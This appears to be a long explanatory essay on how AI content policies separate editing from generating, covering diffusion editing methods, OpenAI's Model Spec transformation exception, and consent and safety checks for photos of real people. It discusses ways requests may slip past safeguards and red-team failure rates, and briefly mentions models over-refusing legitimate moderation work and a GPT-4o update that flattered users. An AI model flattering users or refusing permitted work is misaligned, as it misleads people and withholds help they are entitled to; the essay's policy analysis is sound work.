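# Transformation versus generation as a distinction in AI content policies

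## What separates editing from generating in an AI system

For the purpose of AI content rules, *transformation* means producing an output by changing content the user has supplied, such as a photograph or document, and *generation* means producing an output from a written request alone. *Supplied content* is any text, image, audio or file the user gives the system to work on. Companies and legislators often write different rules for transformation and generation. Some rules let a system edit material that it would refuse to create. Others forbid certain edits to a photograph of a real person but are less strict about a similar picture of nobody in particular.

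One user uploads a photograph of a woman standing in a garden in a winter coat and asks for a brighter version. Another uploads the same photograph and asks to see the woman on a railway platform in Lisbon. A third uploads nothing and types "a woman in a winter coat standing in a garden". Only the third request is generation. Yet the Lisbon picture keeps almost nothing of the original photograph except the woman, and a current system makes it by much the same process as the picture made from text alone. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools, a figure that combines edits and new images.

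### Generating a picture from noise

Many image generators are diffusion models. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced the method that made them practical. In training, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to a real picture until only static remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise so that the program can subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static and removes a little noise at each step. Later systems add a text prompt that steers every step. McCormick (2022), in a tutorial on the open image model Stable Diffusion, describes the prompt as hints about what the damaged picture used to be, although there is no original picture when the program starts from pure static.

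The noising half of the process follows a short formula:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, written as a long list of numbers, $x_t$ is the same picture after $t$ steps of noising, and $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size as the picture. The number $a_t$ starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as $t$ grows. It is the product of the terms $1-\beta_s$ for every step $s$ up to $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the variance of the noise added at step $s$. So $\sqrt{a_t}$ is the weight of the picture and $\sqrt{1-a_t}$ is the weight of the noise. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out that the formula also lets a program jump to any step without working through the earlier ones, which image editing uses.

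### Starting from a partly noised upload

Meng, He and colleagues (2021) noticed in *SDEdit* that a diffusion model's denoising process can start from any intermediate noise level, not just from pure noise. Their method adds noise to the user's picture up to an intermediate level, then has the model remove it. The noise destroys fine detail but leaves the coarse layout, so the model fills in new detail over the old composition. Most software that offers this kind of image-to-image editing has a strength setting, between 0 and 1, that controls how much noise is added to the upload.

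Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with the variance $\beta_s$ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. If strength means the share of those steps that the program applies to the upload, the weights come out like this:

| Strength | Noising step | Weight of the photograph | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 750 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
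| 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

The photograph and the noise have equal weight at about step 260. Other models use different schedules, so the exact numbers will differ, but the general pattern holds. At a setting of 0.1, the woman's skin texture and the leaves in the garden change slightly. At 1.0, the uploaded photograph has practically no influence, and the program is generating from words. Meng and colleagues describe the two extremes in the same way, with zero returning the user's own picture and one returning a random sample. They found that settings between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for turning rough colour strokes into realistic scenes. Higher settings gave more realism but less resemblance to what the user had drawn. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a popular software library, values near 1.0 produce images that no longer match the input in meaning.

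The same kind of procedure runs at every point on this scale, so drawing a line between editing and generating requires picking a number, and that number would mean different things in different models.

What the picture shows, however, can change suddenly. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added varying amounts of noise to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and then restored them. With a little noise, a leopard came back as a leopard with different eyes. Around the halfway point, the odds of getting the same kind of object back dropped sharply, and the leopard might return as a wolf or a butterfly. Some small details survived the change. The wolf had eyes, nose and ears like the leopard's, and the butterfly had the leopard's colours and black spots. The model worked without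 a text prompt, which in a commercial tool would keep a portrait a portrait. The experiment also measured changes in the kind of object, and a person's identity is a finer distinction. For both reasons, the halfway point doesn't show when a face stops being recognisable. But the experiment does show that a picture can keep some of the original's details without still showing the same thing, a difference the word "edit" obscures.

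### Masks and instructions

Strength acts on the whole picture, whereas inpainting confines the change to a region the user marks with a mask. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) showed how to do this with an ordinary diffusion model that had no special training for the task. At each step, the program takes the area outside the mask from the upload and adds noise, using the formula above, to the level that the step requires. It joins this to the area inside the mask, which comes from the model's own output and began as pure noise. In its simplest form, the method gave poor results, such as filling a gap in a picture of a dog with fur that had the right texture but made no sense as part of the dog. Going back and forth over each stretch of steps several times fixed most of this, with little further benefit after about ten passes.

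An inpainted picture is part photograph and part generation, with the mask marking a definite border between them. If the mask covers a woman's coat, the face is still her own, but the model generates whatever replaces the coat, because the camera recorded nothing underneath it. Laws on fake nudes are largely about composites of this sort. Lugmayr and colleagues tested masks that hid half the image, and they designed their method to handle masks that hide nearly all of it.

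Many users now draw no mask and set no strength. They type what they want. Earlier methods needed a description of the finished picture, whereas an instruction names only the change; the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) gives "Remove the hat" as an example and treats Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, as the first to train a model on such commands. Their network receives the upload and the instruction as two separate inputs. At each step it predicts the noise three times: with neither input, with the upload alone, and with both. Writing $y$ for the upload, $c$ for the instruction, $\varnothing$ for a blank and $e$ for the prediction, the program combines the three as

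$$\tilde e = e(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[\,e(y,\varnothing)-e(\varnothing,\varnothing)\,] + s_T\,[\,e(y,c)-e(y,\varnothing)\,]$$

The first bracket isolates what the upload contributes, and the second isolates what the instruction adds to it. Raising $s_I$ keeps the result closer to the original photograph, while raising $s_T$ moves it closer to the requested change. Both settings are continuous, like the single setting they replace.

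This design has a consequence that is easy to miss. The upload is no longer the starting material. It is information that the model consults while it builds a picture out of noise. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, took the idea to its end with a single network for both jobs. It learns the distribution

$$p(x \mid y, c)$$

that is, how probable each possible output $x$ is, given a context image $y$ and an instruction $c$. When the user supplies a picture, the network edits. When $y$ is empty, the same network generates from scratch. During training the noise goes onto the target picture, and the context image sits beside it, clean. The follow-up model makes the point in its controls. The function that runs it, as Hugging Face's *Flux2* documents it, has no strength setting at all. It has an optional slot for an image, empty by default, and it draws its starting noise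 from a random generator whether or not the user fills that slot.

Ordinary photo software brightens the garden picture by raising its pixel values, which leaves every leaf in place. A newer system can answer the same request by producing an entirely new picture that closely resembles the old one. How close the resemblance is depends on how good the system is. OpenAI advertises its September 2026 model as better at changing only what the user asked for, which would be a pointless claim about a tool that copied the rest of the picture. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), after early testing, found the model much better than its predecessor at keeping people and pets looking like themselves. That improvement matters for policy because a weak editor asked to move the woman to Lisbon would have shown someone who only resembled her.

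### Text

Language models make the same point more starkly. Such a model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It picks each from probabilities that depend on everything before it. When a user pastes in a letter in Portuguese and asks for English, the model generates every word of the English version. In symbols, with $y$ now standing for the letter and $c$ for the request, the probability of the whole translation is

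$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid y, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}, y, c)$$

Without $y$, this becomes the formula for writing a letter from a request alone. A translation differs from a fresh letter because the source narrows the choice so much. A competent translator could produce a few dozen reasonable versions of a given sentence, while "write a letter to my landlord" sets few limits on the result. How much the source narrows the choice depends on the task. Correcting the spelling leaves the model almost no freedom, and translating leaves a little more. Summarizing requires the model to decide what to drop. Turning the letter into a short story, or writing the landlord's reply, uses the source as little more than a prompt.

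*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also describes running the noise-and-restore experiment on text, using a diffusion language model and WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles. A strength setting for prose is therefore conceivable, although chatbots do not offer one.

### Cases that fall in between

The definitions at the start classify requests only by whether the user supplied something to change. For several common uses, that distinction seems irrelevant.

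Batifol and colleagues distinguish local editing, such as recolouring a car, from generative editing, in which the model extracts a subject from a picture and reproduces it somewhere else. In their demonstration, the model starts with a photograph of a woman whose face is partly covered. It removes the obstruction, then shows her taking a selfie in the streets of Freiburg, then makes it snow. All of this is transformation if the term covers any change to an existing image, but the model generated the streets and the part of her face that was covered.

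A sketch also counts as supplied content. ChatGPT now lets a user draw a rough doodle and turns it into a finished image, so nearly everything in the result comes from the model. The supplied picture may itself be AI-generated. Batifol and colleagues generate a cartoon bird from a text prompt, then upload that image and have the model place the bird in a bar with a beer. The first request is generation and the second is transformation, even though the user never supplied an image from outside the system.

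A user who asks for a picture of a famous actor by name uploads nothing, so the request counts as generation, yet the picture may show a real person. The likeness comes from the photographs and captions on which the developer trained the model. To build the training data for InstructPix2Pix, for example, Brooks and colleagues used captions from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. One caption describes Kate Hudson arriving at the Golden Globes. A language model wrote an instruction to make her look like a zombie, along with a new caption to match. Stable Diffusion then generated the "before" and "after" pictures from captions like these, with no photograph to work from.

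Most people are not famous enough for that to work without fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new examples. The survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) explains the method that *DreamBooth* (2022) introduced. Someone takes three to five pictures of a subject and pairs them with a prompt containing a unique identifier, a word that will then stand for that subject. After training, any prompt that contains the word produces that particular dog or person. *The Big Data Myth* (2023) mentions that the model may learn one specific person so thoroughly that it loses the general idea of a person, and that the method includes a correction for this. According to *From Pampas to Pixels* (2024), a technique called LoRA reduces the memory needed for training by approximating the changes to the model with much smaller tables of numbers.

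When a model has been fine-tuned on photographs of a person, it can produce pictures of them from a text prompt alone, and it is unclear whether those pictures count as edits. Somebody did supply photographs, but earlier, and that may not be the person writing the prompt. The same picture of someone can therefore come from an uploaded photograph, the developer's training data or a file of fine-tuned weights, and a rule about uploads covers only the first of these.

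### Four reasons for drawing a line

Since the machinery supplies no boundary, policies that draw one must take it from somewhere else. Four reasons recur, and they concern different people.

One difference between editing and generating is what the user already has. Somebody who asks an AI system to translate a document already has the text, and may gain less from the system than somebody who asks it to write the document from scratch. OpenAI's transformation exception, which lets a model transform some supplied text that it would refuse to write itself, is based mainly on this reasoning.

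Another reason to distinguish editing from generating is that an uploaded photograph usually shows a real person, who may not know that anyone is editing it. Rules for image tools and laws on fake nudes are based on that person's interests, so supplied content counts against a request, whereas under OpenAI's rule it counts in favour.

Editing a photograph also raises copyright questions because it uses the photographer's work. A woman in a photograph may have agreed to the edit without the photographer's agreement, and the edited copy can infringe the photographer's rights in a way that an unrelated picture of a garden would not.

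The last criterion is how much was changed. The European Union's labelling rules make an allowance for standard editing, and ownership under US copyright law depends on what a human contributed. Both need some measure of change, and the choice of measure affects the answer. Brightening a photograph of a woman in a garden changes nearly every pixel, so it is a large edit by pixel count. Inpainting a small object into her hand alters far fewer pixels but may change what the photograph appears to prove.

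## OpenAI's rule for text that the user supplies

The transformation exception is part of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. Under the Spec, a model should refuse to write a pamphlet recruiting young people to the Islamic State, but it should translate such a pamphlet into English for a content moderator who pastes it in and can't read the original language. The translation could be nearly identical to the pamphlet that the model refused to write.

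### From a blanket permission to three tiers

OpenAI published the first draft, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), in May 2024 as guidance for researchers and the workers who label training data. It had not yet used the document in that form. Under the draft's exception for transformation, the model should never refuse to transform or analyse content that the user had supplied. Read literally, this exception covered any material.

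*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the draft, criticised the neighbouring rule on information hazards (information that is dangerous to spread) for covering both help with catastrophic weapons and encouragement of self-harm. It argued for two separate rules, because one had to be much harder to work around than the other. The same objection applies to a blanket exception, which loosens every rule equally, however serious the harm that rule is meant to prevent.

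In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote the chapter on refusals, which it called "Stay in bounds". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the chapter as covering every reason a model should refuse a request, so any exception now had to fit inside it. The blogger Mowshowitz set out the resulting tiers in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. They differ in whether it matters that the user supplied the text.

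| Tier | What it covers | May the model transform a copy that the user supplies? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No |
| Restricted | Information hazards and sensitive personal data | Yes |
| Sensitive | Material such as erotica and gore, acceptable only in some contexts | Yes |

The important change is in the top row. If a user supplies sexual material about a child, the model can't translate, summarise or tidy it, whatever the purpose. By October 2025 the exception for the other two tiers had grown to several paragraphs, and OpenAI promised to comply only with "limited requests".

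OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists new guidance on context, oversight and agency, and the removal of most style advice, but no change to the treatment of supplied text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The exception has therefore probably survived, though neither account quotes it, and its wording may have changed since the October 2025 version, which is detailed enough to work through.

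### What the model may and may not do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives seven examples of permitted tasks: translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. The user must have put the text into the conversation directly. A link or the title of a book isn't enough, because the model would then be fetching the disallowed content for the user. The rule is justified by the user already having the text, and a person who knows the title of a dangerous manual may never have seen a page of it.

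Any restricted or sensitive content in the output must come from the input. The model may not add new disallowed content, refine dangerous details or guess at missing parts, and it may not clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful or illicit use. If a user supplies dangerous instructions with one illegible quantity, the model may translate them but must leave the gap, because filling in even one plausible quantity would be generation. The ban on additions is the rule's main protection against users who sometimes present a request for new material as a translation or a repair.

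This ban is hard to reconcile with correcting grammar. Improving the language of an insulting letter is easy to distinguish from improving its content, but in a technical procedure the two can be the same. A comma can determine which of two steps comes first, and correcting a garbled sentence can make an unusable instruction usable. To comply with the ban, the model would have to leave such sentences uncorrected.

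The exception covers only information, not actions. An AI agent that can run programs may not delete a company's files and justify it as "translating" a written instruction into commands. A good cause doesn't widen the exception either. A researcher who studies hate speech can have the model classify a collection of real posts, but can't have it write new disallowed posts to add to the collection.

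OpenAI also ranks its rules by authority. "Root" rules rank highest, and neither developers nor users can override them. The company describes root rules as mostly prohibitions, yet it gives this permission root status. The permission needs that status because the bans on hateful and extremist content are also root rules, and an exception with less authority could not override them. But a developer who builds a homework helper for children might reasonably tell the model not to translate erotica, and on a strict reading, a root rule to comply would override that instruction. The phrase "limited requests" may leave room for such an instruction.

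The exception lifts only the policies on restricted and sensitive content. A separate root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour still applies to supplied text. If two root rules truly conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

### Three requests

In the first of the Spec's two examples, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether weed is legal and where to get it. The Spec treats the German sentence as the correct response and a refusal as a violation. The case is easy because the output contains only the user's question. It may be too easy, since asking whether something is legal hardly reveals a criminal plan, and most people would want the question translated even if the Spec had no exception. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version don't help with difficult cases because several considerations already settle their answers, and the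 same is true of this older example.

In the other example, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet with only each person's name, class year and phone number. Phone numbers are personal data, so the request falls into the restricted tier. The model should still produce the spreadsheet, because all three columns come from the file. If the user had also asked it to find each person's current employer and add a fourth column, the exception would not have covered that column.

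A user might paste in a plan for getting into a neighbour's house while the family is on holiday, and ask for a numbered list with any gaps filled. OpenAI's rule for user-supplied text allows neither part of this request. To fill the gaps, the model would have to invent the missing parts. Numbering the steps is only formatting, but the rule on illicit behaviour forbids "improvements to user-provided plans", and the transformation exception doesn't lift that rule.

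A court interpreter who supplies the same plan in Polish and asks for it in English, however, has given no sign of wanting to burgle anyone. OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions when they are unclear and never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In its bomb example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius as a geometry problem, but refuse the same calculation if the user has said they want to build the bomb. What users reveal about their purpose can therefore matter more than whether they supplied the text.

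Another example in the Spec shows how hard it can be to separate supplied text from a request. A user asks for a classified advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn, "No white people". The model should write the advertisement but leave out the racial exclusion, even though the user supplied those words. If the user had typed out a complete advertisement containing them and asked for a grammar check, the request would have resembled one of the permitted tasks, and the result could have been identical to the advertisement the user wanted. Every prompt is text that somebody supplied, so the exception needs to distinguish a finished piece of content from a description of one, and OpenAI doesn't define that distinction. Other rules might still decide this case, for instance if the advertisement broke a housing law.

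### What the user gains from the output

OpenAI's reason for the exception is that a user who already has the content can do little more harm once the model has transformed it. The comparison is between having the source alone and having both the source and the output. If $H$ is the size of a possible harm and $P$ its probability, the added risk is

$$\Delta R = H\,[\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{source and output}) - P(\text{harm}\mid\text{source alone})\,]$$

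When a model writes a text from nothing, the second probability would be the probability of harm if the user has no text at all, which may be far lower. The argument works well when the source is already as useful as the output. For example, someone who reads German fluently and asks for an English translation of a German document gains some convenience but no knowledge.

OpenAI also supports this by noting that many tools without advanced AI can already encode, format, spell-check or translate text. Refusing these tasks would then achieve little, even if the output were useful. But the list omits paraphrasing, summarising and classifying, which the exception also covers and which leave the most to the model's judgement.

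Translation is a hard case for the argument that transforming a text adds little because the user already has it. A technical document in a language the user can't read is nearly useless to them until it is translated, so translating it may help them about as much as writing it would. OpenAI therefore has to rely on the argument that the user could get the translation from other software. That argument is convincing for ordinary prose but weaker for difficult technical writing, where a strong model may correctly translate a passage that a simpler program garbles. A good translator also resolves ambiguities, but the rule forbids the model to clarify harmful instructions.

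Summaries raise a different problem, because a user who "already has the content" may not understand it. They may have two thousand pages of papers and not know which five matter. Every statement in a faithful summary comes from those pages, so the model adds nothing in the sense that the rule forbids. But the summary still saves weeks of reading, which may have been the main obstacle for someone trying to piece together a dangerous method from scattered sources.

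Classification usually outputs a word that was not in the source. This is harmless when a moderator asks whether a post is hateful. But when an employer uploads a staff list and asks the model to mark who is probably gay or Muslim, the labels are sensitive personal data that the employer did not have before. The ban on inferring missing content should rule out this request, although the inclusion of "classifying" among the permitted tasks would, taken alone, allow it.

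The rule is also weak on persuasive writing. Its ban on refining dangerous details suits material that is dangerous because of the facts in it, such as instructions for a weapon, but a recruiting pamphlet contains few such facts. If the model corrects the pamphlet's grammar and translates it into five more languages, it adds no new claims, yet the pamphlet can now reach and convince people who would never have read the original.

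### People outside the conversation

The argument that the user already has the content also covers harm to other people in some cases. If a stalker already knows an address, putting it into a table tells the stalker nothing new, and the person who lives there is in no more danger than before. But this holds only when the harm depends on what the user learns. When the output itself does the harm, as with the pamphlet, a small gain to the user doesn't show that the loss to others is small.

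The alumni directory falls somewhere between the two. The alumni gave their numbers to the school, presumably so that classmates could look them up, and a PDF is enough for that. A spreadsheet can also be loaded straight into a program for sending bulk messages, which is as useful to a fraudster as to a reunion organiser. Ordinary software can extract a table from a PDF, so refusing would do little to protect the alumni. That is a fair defence of OpenAI's answer, but it shows only that refusing would be futile, and nobody has asked the alumni whether they mind.

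Sexual writing about a real person is a harder case. Suppose a user supplies an explicit story about a named colleague and asks for a better-worded version. The exception seems to apply, because erotica is in the sensitive tier, paraphrase is a listed task, and the user already has the story. It doesn't take the colleague's interests into account. OpenAI has promised a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn in any future adult mode, but the transformation rule has no matching limit on stories about identifiable people. A model might still refuse under a different policy, such as one on harassment or privacy.

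OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the rights and permissions to provide their material, because its terms of use forbid users from violating the rights of others. This is a sensible way to assign blame if something goes wrong, but it gives no protection against a user who intends to violate those rights.

The 2026 revision could change how a model weighs such cases. According to Newsroom America, its value of care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and harm minimization includes the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Any of these could support treating the directory more cautiously than the 2025 example did, at least where the conversation hints at what the spreadsheet is for.

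### Checks outside the model

OpenAI responds to the worry about misuse by saying that the model is only one safeguard. The 2025 Spec mentions others, such as blocking particular requests, monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports about unauthorised content. It leaves these outside the rule because the model often lacks the context to tell misuse from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says more generally that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which also relies on monitoring and enforcement. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who break or get around the rules may lose access.

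This division of work is reasonable for some kinds of harm. A single request to reformat a directory gives the model almost no evidence about the user's intent. A monitoring system that detects an account reformatting forty directories from forty schools in an afternoon has much better evidence, and it can act without requiring every reunion organiser to justify their request.

OpenAI's reply moves the decision to a stage where more information is available, so it works less well for a single serious request, which may have no such stage. Penalties come after the user has the output. Reports depend on somebody noticing, and the person harmed may not learn for months, if ever, that an AI system was involved. A moderator's and a recruiter's translations of the same pamphlet may also look identical in the logs, since the difference lies in what each person does with the file afterwards.

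### Whether models follow the rule

Both of the Spec's examples for this rule mark a refusal as the wrong answer. Neither shows a model wrongly complying, for instance by filling in the missing quantity. OpenAI apparently wrote the rule to counter excessive caution. A model trained to avoid offensive material may refuse to process it even when a moderator needs it labeled or a historian needs it translated.

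*SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. It cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, which OpenAI's Spec ruled out. OpenAI accepts that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec and can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answer for reasons that fail in an unfamiliar case. For example, a model could learn to refuse whenever certain words appear. That would look correct in tests of writing, but the model would wrongly refuse to translate a user's text containing those words.

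In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of scenarios. The company reads the results as a broad improvement over time, helped slightly by judging older models against newer rules. Such a test can show that models follow a section poorly, but it has too few scenarios for each statement to compare how often a model refuses to summarise a racist speech with how often it refuses to translate one.

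Measuring that would require matched requests. A tester could ask a model to translate, summarise and classify the same offensive passage, then repeat each task with a harmless passage of similar length and difficulty. The difference in refusals would show the effect of the offensive content. The test would also need passages with dangerous parts missing, to count how often the model fills them in, because otherwise a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

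### Anthropic's case-by-case approach

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handles user-supplied text mainly through general judgement. Its counterpart to the Spec is Claude's constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh factors such as how likely and severe the harm from a request might be, how many people it would affect, and how much Claude's help adds beyond what is freely available. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the 2026 revision widened the difference, if anything.

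The last of these is close to OpenAI's reason for the transformation exception. OpenAI uses it to justify a rule that the model applies, while Anthropic treats it as one consideration that others can outweigh. The results will often be the same. Under either approach, the model would translate a question about weed into German. The results could differ for the unreadable technical document. OpenAI's rule lists translation as a permitted task, whereas a model following Anthropic's approach can consider how dangerous the contents are and whether this user could have understood them without help. It can also consider the effect on the colleague in the explicit story. Like OpenAI, Anthropic prohibits some content whatever the other considerations, including child sexual abuse material.

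OpenAI's argument for explicit rules applies well to text that the user supplies. A model sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's situation or what other safeguards exist, so a specific rule makes its responses to similar requests more consistent. People outside the company can also read the rule and dispute it. A moderator who needs ten thousand posts classified has good reason to prefer a rule, because a model that judges each post afresh may unpredictably refuse a few hundred of them. However, the rule still permits a task when it is the one thing a dangerous user could not do alone.

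## How image tools treat an uploaded photograph of a person

OpenAI gives its models more freedom with text that a user supplies than with text the models would have to write themselves. With images of people, it has mostly been stricter about editing a supplied photograph than about generating a new image. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) barred users from editing an image of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Users could create an image without consent, provided they didn't intend to impersonate, harass, defraud or otherwise harm anyone.

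Someone who wanted a picture of their neighbour in a party hat therefore needed the neighbour's permission to start from a photograph, but not to start from a description. The difference makes some sense, because a description such as "a bald man of about sixty with a grey moustache" will almost certainly produce someone else. The model has never learned the neighbour's face, and the photograph supplies it.

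### The 2025 rules for public figures and children

OpenAI's earlier image tools, the DALL·E series, had technical measures meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. The company changed this approach in March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT a model that could both create pictures and alter uploaded ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for that release, lists image-to-image transformation first among the new capabilities that carry risks. In the launch announcement, which Diffus reproduces, OpenAI promised "heightened restrictions" whenever images of real people were part of the conversation, particularly on nudity and graphic violence.

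OpenAI then extended its safeguards for editing uploaded photorealistic pictures of people to generating images of public figures by name, such as when a user typed a senator's name. The safeguards aimed to block erotic, hateful and violent material that broke OpenAI's policies, along with any photorealistic picture of a public figure under 18. This makes sense because a famous name, like an uploaded photograph, can produce an image of a recognisable person.

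Public figures could also opt out of having the model depict them. Willison (2025), in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether many would rush to do so. An opt-out doesn't help private people much, since their photos are usually uploaded without a name.

The rules for children separated editing from generating more sharply. At launch, nobody could edit an uploaded photorealistic image of a child, even to remove a stain from their own son's school photograph. Users could still generate a photorealistic child from a text description if the picture complied with OpenAI's other policies. The editing rule protects real children from manipulation, and a child generated from text isn't a real person.

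To enforce its ban on editing photorealistic images of children, OpenAI built a classifier that sorted uploads by whether they showed a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child, or neither. Pictures showing both an adult and a child were classified as "child", so the ban covered most family portraits. The classifier also put doubtful cases in the child category, so some young-looking adults were refused edits. OpenAI said it would consider allowing edits of children later. Its 2026 system cards describe extra evaluation for higher-risk categories involving minors, but do not make clear whether the ban remains.

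OpenAI also compares each upload with a database of known child sexual abuse material, using software from the child-protection organisation Thorn. If it confirms a match, it rejects the file, reports it to the US clearing house for such material and bans the account. This check works mainly for uploads. Newly generated pictures have no earlier copy to match, so OpenAI has to rely on classifiers for them.

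### One photograph, several checks

OpenAI's April 2026 *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its September *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describe the checks that a request now passes through. For example, a user might upload the photograph of the woman in the garden and ask to see her in handcuffs outside a jeweller's shop.

The request is checked before it reaches the image model. In 2025 the chat model itself could refuse at this stage. Images 2.0 used safety classifiers, and Images 2.5 uses language models that compare the request with OpenAI's policies. A crime novelist might type the same words to illustrate a chapter, so the wording alone gives little reason to refuse.

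Input blocking comes next. A separate safety model, which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt, examines both the text and the photograph. Images 2.5 adds a combined analysis of the two, intended to catch malicious edits. This addition matters a great deal for this request because the text and the photograph, which shows a woman in a coat, are objectionable only in combination.

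If the request passes, the image model makes the picture, and the same safety model checks it before the user sees it. Output blocking can catch things the prompt didn't suggest, such as a wound the image model added on its own. The handcuffs are harder to catch because a picture of this woman under arrest, which may be defamatory, could look just as realistic as an ordinary illustration of an invented woman under arrest. The safety model needs to know about the upload to tell them apart. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it examines the upload again at this stage.

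Any image that gets through carries C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and an invisible watermark called SynthID. These can help someone show later that the arrest never happened, but they don't stop the user from sending the picture to her employer.

### What the published tests measure

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. A grading model classified each result ten times, and the consensus determined whether the picture broke the rules. OpenAI then checked which of the forbidden pictures its safeguards would have caught. It tested both the standard "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons before generating an image.

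| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

If $v$ is the share of images that break the rules and $d$ is the share of those that the checks catch, the share of all attempts that puts a forbidden picture in front of the user is

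$$v\,(1-d)$$

That gives about 0.9% for instant mode and 0.8% for thinking mode. The checks missed a much larger share of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode (an eighth) than in instant mode, but there were fewer to catch because OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn a bad request into a safe one.

A check on the words of a prompt probably works less well when the user uploads a photograph, because an instruction like "Take off her coat" contains far less information than a full description of a scene. OpenAI gives no separate result for requests that include a picture, so its figures for the prompt check can't confirm this.

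The September test compared two versions of the new model with Images 2.0. Sunburst, the version for more precise work, showed the user a forbidden picture in 1.09% of attempts. The faster Flare did so in 1.41%, and Images 2.0 in 1.64%. Neither version's difference from Images 2.0 on this measure was statistically significant. Images 2.0 had scored about 0.9% in April, so the two tests probably differ too much to compare.

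Sunburst failed on 0.52% of sexual prompts. It kept this rate low mostly by blocking, which stopped 89.1% of these attempts, compared with 21.9% across all categories. OpenAI has no separate category for requests involving uploads. It puts "image-based requests" under "Other", together with religious satire, attempts to trick the safeguards and compromising pictures of real people, so Sunburst's 1.64% failure rate in that category reveals very little about edits. The 2025 tests don't give separate results for uploads either. OpenAI's automated attacks included conversations with and without uploads but pooled the results, and its test on real-world scenarios used only text prompts.

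All these rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't apply to the 3 billion images that people make each week. But even if only one request in 10,000 were as hostile as the test prompts, a failure rate of 1.09% would let through about 3,300 forbidden pictures a week.

### Consent in Sora

OpenAI developed its most detailed consent rules for video. When it released its first video model, Sora, in December 2024, it let only a small group of users upload pictures of real people. OpenAI told the US Senate in a letter that it did this because of potential misuse. By March 2026, users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

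Sora also had *characters*, earlier called cameos. A person could add their appearance and voice to the app, choose who could use them, and withdraw that permission at any time. They could see and delete any video that included them, including other people's drafts. They could also set stricter limits, for example to prevent videos that put them in embarrassing situations or majorly changed their appearance. OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures who had not set up a character.

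Both routes used supplied material showing a real person, but OpenAI put tighter limits on ordinary uploads than on characters, probably because the evidence of consent was weaker. A character came with controls that belonged to the person shown, whereas an upload came with a promise from somebody else, who could easily lie. Even an honest promise may cover less than it seems to, since a friend who agreed to appear in a birthday video hasn't agreed to appear in whatever the user makes next. Access to drafts was a sensible way to address the limited scope of that consent.

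Consent works badly for the dead. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that Martin Luther King Jr.'s family had to complain before OpenAI allowed representatives and estates to request that Sora exclude a person's likeness. It also reported that OpenAI insisted on "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures.

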